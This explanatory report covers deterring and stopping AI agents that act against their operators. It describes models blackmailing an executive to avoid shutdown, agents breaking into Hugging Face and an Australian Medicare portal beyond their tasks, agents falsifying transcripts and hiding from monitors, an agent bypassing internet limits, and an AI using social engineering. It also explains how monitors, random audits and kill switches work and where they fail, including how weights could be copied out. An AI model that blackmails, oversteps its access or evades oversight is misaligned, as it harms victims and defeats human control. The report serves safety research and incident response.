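The best evidence on whether AI models respond to threats comes from a blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. A model working inside a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 with system prompts that gave the probability of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. The models also mentioned the probability more often in their written reasoning.

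These effects are real, but the models may still blackmail often. If they had started at the rates Anthropic found, even a fall of 49 points would have left R1's blackmail rate at 30% and Opus 4's at 47%.

The researchers also told the models about consequences for others. In one version an engineering team would lose their jobs, and in another the company would deactivate other agent instances. Neither had a consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the consequences in their answers. The authors conclude that self-preservation outweighed the harm to others. This casts doubt on controlling one copy by threatening the others.

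*From 8B to Frontier*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, reports a larger test of 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. Some prompts warned that a compliance team would review the model's actions, and others promised that no human would see them.

| Model and behaviour | No message about review | Told of a review | Told nobody would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 91% | 71% | 95% |
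| DeepSeek V3.2, blackmail | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaking secrets | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, blackmail | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It seems a credible audit could restrain GPT-4.1. V3.2 hardly reacted. V4 Pro leaked far less when it was told of a review than when it was promised privacy, but this was because the promise increased leaking. The warning did not reduce leaking compared with a prompt that mentioned neither.

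Even GPT-4.1's improvement may not be due to deterrence. Mentioning a compliance team also suggests what the operator wants, so the model may have treated the warning as an instruction, a possibility the write-up acknowledges. A direct instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate to 9%, a far larger reduction than the warning produced.

The newest Claude and GPT models in the test stayed at 0 or 1% throughout. If that good conduct is genuine, fear of getting caught doesn't explain it, because it persisted when the prompt promised privacy. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test in its reasoning. An abstract of the original blackmail study, listed by the research training programme MATS, reports that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. When the ICML researchers told models outright that the scenario was an evaluation,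 Opus 4's behaviour barely changed, while Sonnet 4's improved as much as it did under a high chance of audit. A clean score on one well-known scenario is also narrow evidence, since in summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) was still finding other kinds of misaligned behaviour in simulations with newer models.

Threats against the model itself have had less careful study. Someone who had tried various interventions on the blackmail scenario wrote in a comment on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, that warnings such as termination for breaking the rules worked better across all models. They also found that models used an official complaints channel more when the prompt suggested that complaints got results. This evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that a better lawful option can draw models away from a harmful one.

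An operator could reasonably conclude that it should audit its agents often and tell them so, since this takes a line of text and some staff time and seems to help with some models. The tests are much weaker evidence about an escaped system. The party that controlled the models told them the probability of an audit, and they could not check how good the auditors were. An agent on the open internet could test its chances of being detected by leaving a copy on a hacked server and seeing whether anyone found it.

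### Closing off the ways out

Carlsmith puts more hope in restricting what a system can do than in threatening it. Developers can limit a model's abilities, watch its actions, or strengthen the computers and institutions around it. He worries most that advanced systems may find strategies that no human would think of or recognise in progress.

Reviewers can miss even recognisable strategies when they can't check every action. If they check one action in a thousand at random, an escape that takes five actions goes completely unchecked 99.5% of the time. If the escape takes 1,000 actions, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one. But the check comes too late if the agent performs all 1,000 within a few minutes and a human reads the alert the next morning.

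Other AI systems could review far more actions, and faster. But a copy of the same model might collude with the one it is watching, so Carlsmith would rely on weaker models that developers have good reason to trust. He expects restrictions to work best on early systems and is sceptical of any plan that depends on them to contain a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every intellectual task.

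Gruetzemacher expects hardened infrastructure to deter AI systems as well as block them. In his examples, robots could stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical off-switches that no hacker could bypass. A system planning a takeover would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it.

Gruetzemacher argues that a threat to shut down networks or electricity is hard to believe if the shutdown would also cut off food and medicine. Food reserves and backup power would make the threat more believable because leaders would be more willing to carry it out, so civil defence becomes part of deterrence. He limits the claim to systems that deliberately work against human control. If many agents interact and exhaust a shared resource by accident, there is no plan for a threat to discourage.

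He offers no experiment to support this reasoning, and it has a gap. A system that judges its chances to be poor today may wait for them to improve. In the earlier example, escape is worth attempting above a 25% chance of success. If the system expects its chance to rise from 10% this year to 40% next year, it will comply this year and try to escape next year. The defenders have to keep improving fast enough to stop the system's chances from rising.

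### Offering a deal

The remaining term in the comparison is $C$, the value of complying, and Carlsmith calls raising it "rewarding cooperation". A developer might promise a model an amnesty and some benefit for reporting its own misalignment, or that of other AIs, and provide the benefit only if the report led to evidence that people could check. Some benefits wouldn't need conditions. Legal protections for all AI systems would raise $C$ while adding little to the value of a takeover, since a successful takeover would end the legal order that granted them.

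It is hard to reward an AI system without knowing what it wants. Carlsmith suggests storing copies of the model and rewarding it later, when researchers may have better tools for identifying its goals. Deciding how much to offer is a harder problem. A system that gets most of what it wants from a small amount of computing time would be easy to satisfy, but one that always wants more might demand a large fraction of the world's resources. A group of rogue AIs could also make offers that compete with those from humans.

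An AI system also needs a reason to believe the offer. People have already made false offers to AI models in experiments, and later models may learn of this from their training data. Carlsmith proposes a special channel that staff never use for tests or lies. That seems feasible within a laboratory, because the developer controls how it treats its models. A promise that has to survive a bankruptcy or a change of government is much less reliable. The law can bind a company to some extent, but a model without legal personhood can't sue to enforce its contract.

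Better tools for making binding promises would help, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship. An agent that could prove it would keep a bargain could also prove it would carry out a threat, such as damaging a power grid unless people left it alone.

Humans' bargaining power may not last either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that an AI will give humans something in return for cooperation only when it can't get that cooperation elsewhere. Once other machines can do what humans do for it, humans have little left to offer. Carlsmith also thinks deals work best with early, weaker systems, because a dominant one could just take the reward.

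When an agency is dealing with an escape, the timing of the offer matters a great deal. If the agency promised every captured system the same 20 that a compliant system receives, $F$ would rise from 0 to 20, and escape would be worth attempting at any chance of success above zero, because a system that failed would be no worse off than one that complied. Any amnesty for escaped systems has to be clearly worse than the terms for those that never left, for much the same reason that governments are wary of paying ransoms.

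### Does it make sense to punish a machine?

Criminal punishment normally presupposes blame, which presupposes a guilty mind. Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) imagine a case in which a trading agent manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts, and neither the designer nor the machine deserves punishment. They would focus on deterrence instead of blame, since an AI that counts sanctions against an action can respond to them without a guilty mind. Such an AI would come closer than any human to the perfectly calculating criminal of economic theory.

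In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing AI is coherent but unwise. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, so courts could in principle punish AI too. Doing so might serve as a deterrent and express society's condemnation. But it would require radical changes to the law, and they think modest changes to the criminal laws aimed at people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

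*AI Crime*, a Max Planck Institute research project, places AI agents between persons and things. In its view, they may act intentionally without deserving punishment, as young children do, but unlike children they can have a legal compliance mechanism built into their decision-making. It argues that the law should punish the humans who leave this mechanism out.

That last proposal shows how much this kind of deterrence depends on design. Legal penalties will influence an agent if its developer has successfully built it to treat them as costs. But if an agent has escaped against its developer's wishes, its design has already failed in some respect, and the compliance mechanism may have failed too. A user could also try to train the mechanism out of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

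Carlsmith objects to punishment on moral as well as practical grounds. He expects some AI systems to be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. People would then be creating such beings, giving them no way to refuse the work, and threatening to punish them if they disobey. He would at least require the limits on just punishment of humans, such as proportionality and humane treatment, and doubts that human practice sets a high enough standard. He also fears a world in which powerful agents routinely threaten each other. Carrying out a threat means spending effort purely to make things worse for someone else, and he regards conflicts of that kind as perhaps the worst way the future could go.

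Someone who rejects the idea that today's models have interests can still take the second argument seriously. Neither argument rules out stopping an escaped system. Carlsmith counts an action as a threat only if the main reason for it is that the AI doesn't want it. Responders who delete a copy to prevent further damage would do so even if the AI didn't mind, so deletion isn't a threat in this sense. His objection would apply to an agency that kept a captured copy running to make an example of it.

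### After an escape

Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which keeps a target from acting, from compellence, which makes it stop something it has already begun. Once an agent has escaped, deterrence has failed and only compellence is left. The agency would be threatening to delete a system that expects to be deleted, or retrained by its former operator, even if it stops. The agency could promise to preserve one copy in a closed facility, but it would have to make that promise believable within days to a system whose goals it may not know. It would then have to trust that the agent had revealed every other copy.

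Some models have behaved better in tests when they expected a check, so it is too strong to say that AI systems cannot be deterred. Still, nobody can rely on deterring a capable system that is already outside its operator's control. It might respond to a threat or an offer, and trying a modest one may do little harm. But responders won't know in advance whether the system resembles GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3.2, so their plan has to work on a system that ignores every message.

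It may still be possible to punish the people an escaped system needs, such as someone who rents servers or moves money for it. But existing law does not reliably cover such cases. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* examines 20 possible outcomes and finds someone clearly liable for a crime in only one.

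## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about response?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of their response, and outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. The companies' response is probably the best-documented attempt so far to stop AI agents that were acting against their operator's wishes.

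### From intrusion to shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may misbehave.

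The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and restart the tests |
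| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having shut the intruder out, discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own network |
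| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved; it finds and stops one more version on the last day |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

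Accounts of the incident differ on whether OpenAI detected it on 19 or 20 July. On 19 July OpenAI noticed agents misbehaving inside its own network, but did not know they were connected to Hugging Face. The next day its responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those passwords after a break-in to its own systems, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same attack.

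The alert on 19 July concerned a later break-in at OpenAI that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had been inactive after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack much later. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence and might eventually have traced the agents that way.

Even after the alert, five and a half hours passed before anyone began to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's computers. Responding within five and a half hours would be quick for many human intruders, but it was slow for these agents.

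### Who stopped the agents?

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its computers by closing the weakness, replacing stolen passwords and rebuilding the affected machines. It reported the attack to the police but didn't need their help to do this, because it owned the machines. The agents kept running at OpenAI, and between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's internal network. Only OpenAI could stop them, and it too acted simply as the owner of the computers.

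Some of the decline in the attack may not have been caused by either company's responders. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which activity declined, but it could not establish why.

The same division between victim and operator appeared on DseWiki, a website that anyone can edit. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents sharing advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors (Fortune, 2026). When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI ended it. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

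OpenAI had the legal right to stop its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders had traced a suspicious scan of the network to an ExploitGym run and knew that the agents were using a server as a message board, but the on-call staff judged that the run could continue. The people who led the July response also did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since promised to decide who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. A government agency with emergency powers could have the same problem if it had no agreed threshold for using them.

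Better alarms would have helped. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it makes that claim with hindsight. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale, so monitoring cannot fully rely on those records. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert. That system would not have been triggered on 27 June, because staff answered the alert but made the wrong decision.

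The July response also shows that stopping an agent does not remove what it leaves behind. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt its server on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. This is a small example of the risk Gruetzemacher warns about, that containment is lifted before neutralisation is complete.

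To work out what had happened, Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It advises others to choose and check such a model before an emergency. A response agency could do this cheaply, or could arrange in advance with AI companies to use their models without those filters.

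### The Medicare portal and other late discoveries

The agent that entered an Australian government website in June was researching public spending on medicine at OpenAI's request, not taking a hacking test. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

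Government documents released to the Australian parliament trace the response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them:

- The agent entered the portal at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States.
- OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for tips from the public. Its staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.
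- On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The email came 83 days after the breach. The figure of 84 days comes from using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

| Incident | Agent gains access | Operator notices | Operator tells the victim |
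|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July, 8 days later; link to the victim found after 9 | 20 July, after 9 days |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 10 September, after 83 days |

Searching old records caused some of the Medicare delay, but not the 29 days or more after 12 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to warn people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

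By then OpenAI had introduced live monitoring of models in training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's statement that this had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. A single case described by the company itself is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the 83-day delay was avoidable.

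The government lost time too. The portal stayed online for more than five days after the email, partly because the message went to a public inbox and a weekend intervened. When Australia's signals intelligence agency became involved, it scheduled a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. These delays did no harm, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access, but they could matter a great deal if an agent were still spreading.

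In the autumn OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for old incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. An outside agency could hardly repeat that search without the company's logs and a large computing budget.

Other developers had similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). At least three months passed between the start of those tests and public disclosure. That is longer than the Medicare delay, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a company may tell its victims before it tells the public.

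Google's case is less well documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. It gives no dates for when Google noticed or when the companies learned of it. Without those dates, nobody can judge whether Google responded faster than OpenAI.

### When the tester is not the developer

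The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident during a routine cyber test that began on 25 July. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had sometimes gone beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In findings published around the same time, it also described an Anthropic model that used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or help), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

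The 8% rate comes from AISI's cyber exercises, where the agents' job was to attack practice networks built to resemble real ones. They went wrong by attacking or using things outside the exercise. The rate might be lower in work that gives an agent no reason to break into anything, such as ordinary office tasks, but the Medicare case shows that it isn't zero.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and the invented name of a target happened to match a real web address. The model attacked the real website as if it were part of the exercise, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison (2026).

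Such tests make it less clear who has to respond. The tester can stop a run at once, while the developer knows the model best and can check whether it has done the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI didn't hear about the British test for up to nine days. It has since proposed clearer rules for how testers stop a run and whom they tell.

### Inquiries, investigations and pauses

The incidents drew heavy political attention. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security. Many members of Congress, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to the two companies' chief executives, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. The taskforce would also consider whether anyone had committed a crime, and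 the government might refer the case to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), he compares the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program released in 1988 by a student who was convicted for it. He also thinks an attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

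The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure can't have started it, though people often list the investigation among the attack's consequences.

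The companies also restricted themselves. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

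No inquiry, investigation or letter stopped an agent during an incident. Australia formed its taskforce three months after the breach. The pauses kept agents from running and may have prevented further breaches, but OpenAI had already stopped the agents responsible when it announced the pauses. Political pressure may still have made the pauses longer or more likely, and OpenAI's faster warning to New South Wales came after weeks of criticism.

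### Warning shot or engineering failure?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, uses the same words on her blog Planned Obsolescence and thinks it might be the last such warning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also regards the incidents of 2026 as a warning about loss of control, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others see them as ordinary engineering failures.

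There is plenty of evidence of bad engineering. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and METR found that some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had given agents shared passwords and trained the main model to be extremely persistent, then missed several warnings. Security specialists in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly criticize gaps in monitoring and governance.

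The agents' aims were also narrow. The investigators describe them as trying to pass a test rather than gain their freedom. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. They were wrong about that, and the attack did not raise their scores.

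But bad engineering explains only part of what the agents did. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the task, then joined the attack anyway. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent can be dangerous without wanting freedom, and one that treats every barrier as a problem to solve may be just as hard to stop as one that wants to be free.

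Both readings can therefore be true of July. They disagree about whether ordinary security improvements can keep up with more capable models. If agents keep breaking out after companies have fixed the known weaknesses and monitor every run, the warning will look more justified. The breach of 20 September slightly supports the warning, since OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. But OpenAI also noticed that breach and stopped the run, which is what good engineering should achieve.

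Neither side can settle the matter by counting incidents. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The number depends on how hard companies look and what they publish, so a company that searches carefully and reports honestly may appear to have the most dangerous agents.

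None of these cases tested the hardest part of a response either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout. They installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that waited for instructions, not a copy of the model, so once OpenAI ended the runs, nothing was left to send it instructions. The victims wanted the attacks to end, and no government protected the agents. These were not cases of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term, because regaining control was fairly easy once somebody decided to do it. OpenAI could complete its response by moving the model's weights into restricted storage, which it could not have done with a copy running on somebody else's computer.

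## What steps would stop an AI system that has escaped its operator?

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were each able to respond by acting on their own computers. The escaped agent imagined earlier would be harder to stop because it has copied its weights to rented and hacked machines in several countries, and its operator can switch off only the original.

Security teams already have a standard procedure for computer break-ins. NIST's guide to incident response divides it into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, clean-up and recovery; and a review afterwards. Gruetzemacher's sequence for AI is similar, but he lists verification as a separate step. According to the abstract of a talk on AI incident response, published by NIST (2026), the four phases are proven, but each needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. NIST plans to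 update its guide, possibly with a separate part on malfunctions and other unintended actions, but MeriTalk reports that the agency has set no deadlines.

| Step | What responders need | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Records of what the agent did, unusual traffic or computing bills, login records | The operator before an escape; cloud companies, network operators and victims after it |
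| Verify | People who know the model, and evidence from the affected machines | The developer has the first; victims and cloud companies have the second |
| Contain | Control over servers, accounts and network routes | Cloud companies, device owners and network operators; police can sometimes seize machines |
| Neutralise | A list of every copy, stolen password and hidden program, and the access to remove them | Each owner, for its own systems only |
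| Recover | Clean backups, tested barriers and someone who can approve a restart | The operator and the victims |

No single organisation could do all of this. The full list needed for neutralisation is probably the hardest thing to obtain, because each owner sees only part of it.

### Detection

An operator has the best chance of noticing trouble while the agent is still running on the operator's computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The system sends anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

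When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Anthropic got less encouraging results when it ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to evade it. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. These attacks were probably harder to spot than most real misbehaviour, but a capable agent trying to escape might also choose methods that are hard to spot.

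Once a copy runs on somebody else's computer, the operator can no longer see its reasoning or internal activity. Decoys may still help, and NIST, NSA and CISA suggest planting "canaries", which reveal that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A canary could be a false password that does nothing except raise an alarm when someone uses it.

Otherwise the first sign may come from a cloud company that notices odd computing use, or from a victim. A co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, points out that victims hold records the agent didn't write, such as logs of who signed in and what they changed. But organisations typically keep such logs for only 90 days. Australia learned of the Medicare breach about twelve weeks after it happened, when 90-day logs of it would have been days from deletion. Google took roughly four months to confirm that a Gemini model had broken into three companies,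 by which time the companies' logs of the break-ins could have been deleted. Keeping logs for a year would be a cheap precaution.

Escapes of open-weight models would be even harder to detect. People can use and modify these models with little oversight, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND. A cloud company that finds a secret commercial model on a customer's server has strong evidence of theft or escape. Finding an open-weight model is weaker evidence, because thousands of customers may have a good reason to run one.

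### Verification and the decision to act

Responders need to know whether the alarm is real, which model is involved and whether a person is directing it. The developer can compare the suspected agent's behaviour with that of its own copy of the model, but only the affected organisation can see what the agent changed on its systems. The three agencies advise operators to have humans verify the key facts and to cross-check them with AI models from a different family, according to the National Law Review. They also advise checking whether similar agents took part.

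Evidence of whether an agent has reached the internet is easy to misread. When OpenAI reviewed the breach of 20 September, it found that its staff or systems had sometimes assumed that an agent had not reached the internet because it did not get the information it was looking for. The agent had contacted outside services but got nothing useful back, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

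Responders also have to decide how certain they need to be before acting. Suppose that suspending part of a cloud service would cost €1 billion and would prevent €50 billion of damage if the escape were real. If responders think the alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the suspension prevents €0.5 billion of damage on average and isn't worth its cost. At 5%, it prevents €2.5 billion on average, so they should act. Stopping a single training run costs far less, so a much weaker suspicion can justify it.

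Under OpenAI's August rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved it is dangerous.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff shut the run down by hand only after about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all.

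The basis for government action is even less settled. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

Economic damage is one possible threshold for emergency action. Stix and colleagues separate a "deviation" from a "bounded" loss of control at the level of damage that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to identify national-level events. This is useful for classifying an event afterwards, but during an escape it could trigger action too late, because ten copies that are about to multiply may have done no damage yet. The threshold should also take into account the number of copies, how fast they are spreading and whether anyone can still reach the machines.

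### Emergency stops and the ten practices

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping models on its research computers. Each research job gets an identification number. The inference engine (the software and chips that run a model) checks with Control Room whether a job may continue before producing any output for it. If a person or a monitoring system has cancelled the job, the engine stops producing output for it.

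Stopping a model with OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds, because the engines store permissions briefly to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines block every request until it returns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. In November this fail-safe covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

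*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI put the stop in the engine. Researchers write many different programs for their jobs and change them often, so a stop that relied on those programs could easily fail. The engines are fewer and more uniform. The design also keeps an agent from continuing to run by tampering with its own job's code.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September, almost all of the delay came before the order, though a reliable stop button might have reduced the confusion. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results and that the job's other programs may keep running after the model stops.

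That last detail could matter a great deal in an escape. An agent sending its 500-gigabyte weights file to an outside server at one gigabit per second would need about 67 minutes. Control Room could stop the agent from generating further output within 35 seconds, when less than 1% of the file has left, but an ordinary copying program could keep sending the rest. Responders would also have to cut the network connection.

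Other companies sell or are developing similar tools. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. This could hinder an escaped agent that still relies on its former operator's accounts, but it would not block passwords stolen from somebody else.

None of these tools can stop a copy that runs on another engine and never requests permission from Control Room. They are mostly isolation measures, and they are most useful for stopping an agent before its weights get out.

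The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also concentrate on that period. Their main audience is organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover five stages:

- **Preparation.** Operators should give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find mistakes in the barriers. They should pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.
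- **Detection.** They should define what each agent may do, monitor several layers of the system, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. An agent's output may itself contain an attack on the monitor.
- **Response.** They should shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence.
- **Recovery.** They should verify the barriers before restarting.
- **Reporting.** They should tell affected organisations and meet legal duties to inform the government, and voluntarily share further details about the agent's behaviour.

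The agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor breaks or is tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible, since an agent could otherwise gain time by disabling its monitor.

Preparation includes deciding which systems to shut down in an incident. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends a decision tree showing what an organisation can isolate without breaking essential services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations unable to see how far an incident extends may shut down far more than necessary. A detailed map of accounts and data flows therefore makes a narrower, quicker shutdown possible.

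### Containing copies on other people's computers

To work out how to contain an AI system, Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure it needs to keep running: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, the factories that make equipment, and the generation and distribution of power. A system would need all five to function worldwide, but it might survive locally with only some of them. He orders them roughly by how much harm a shutdown would cause, with data centres first and power last.

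For the imagined agent, responders would begin with data centres and networks. They would suspend the rented servers, block traffic between copies, and ask cloud companies to freeze the accounts that pay for the servers. The owner of a hacked machine can unplug it, and if nobody can reach the owner, the police may be able to seize it. Responders should save a copy of the machine's contents where they can, because it may reveal where else the agent went.

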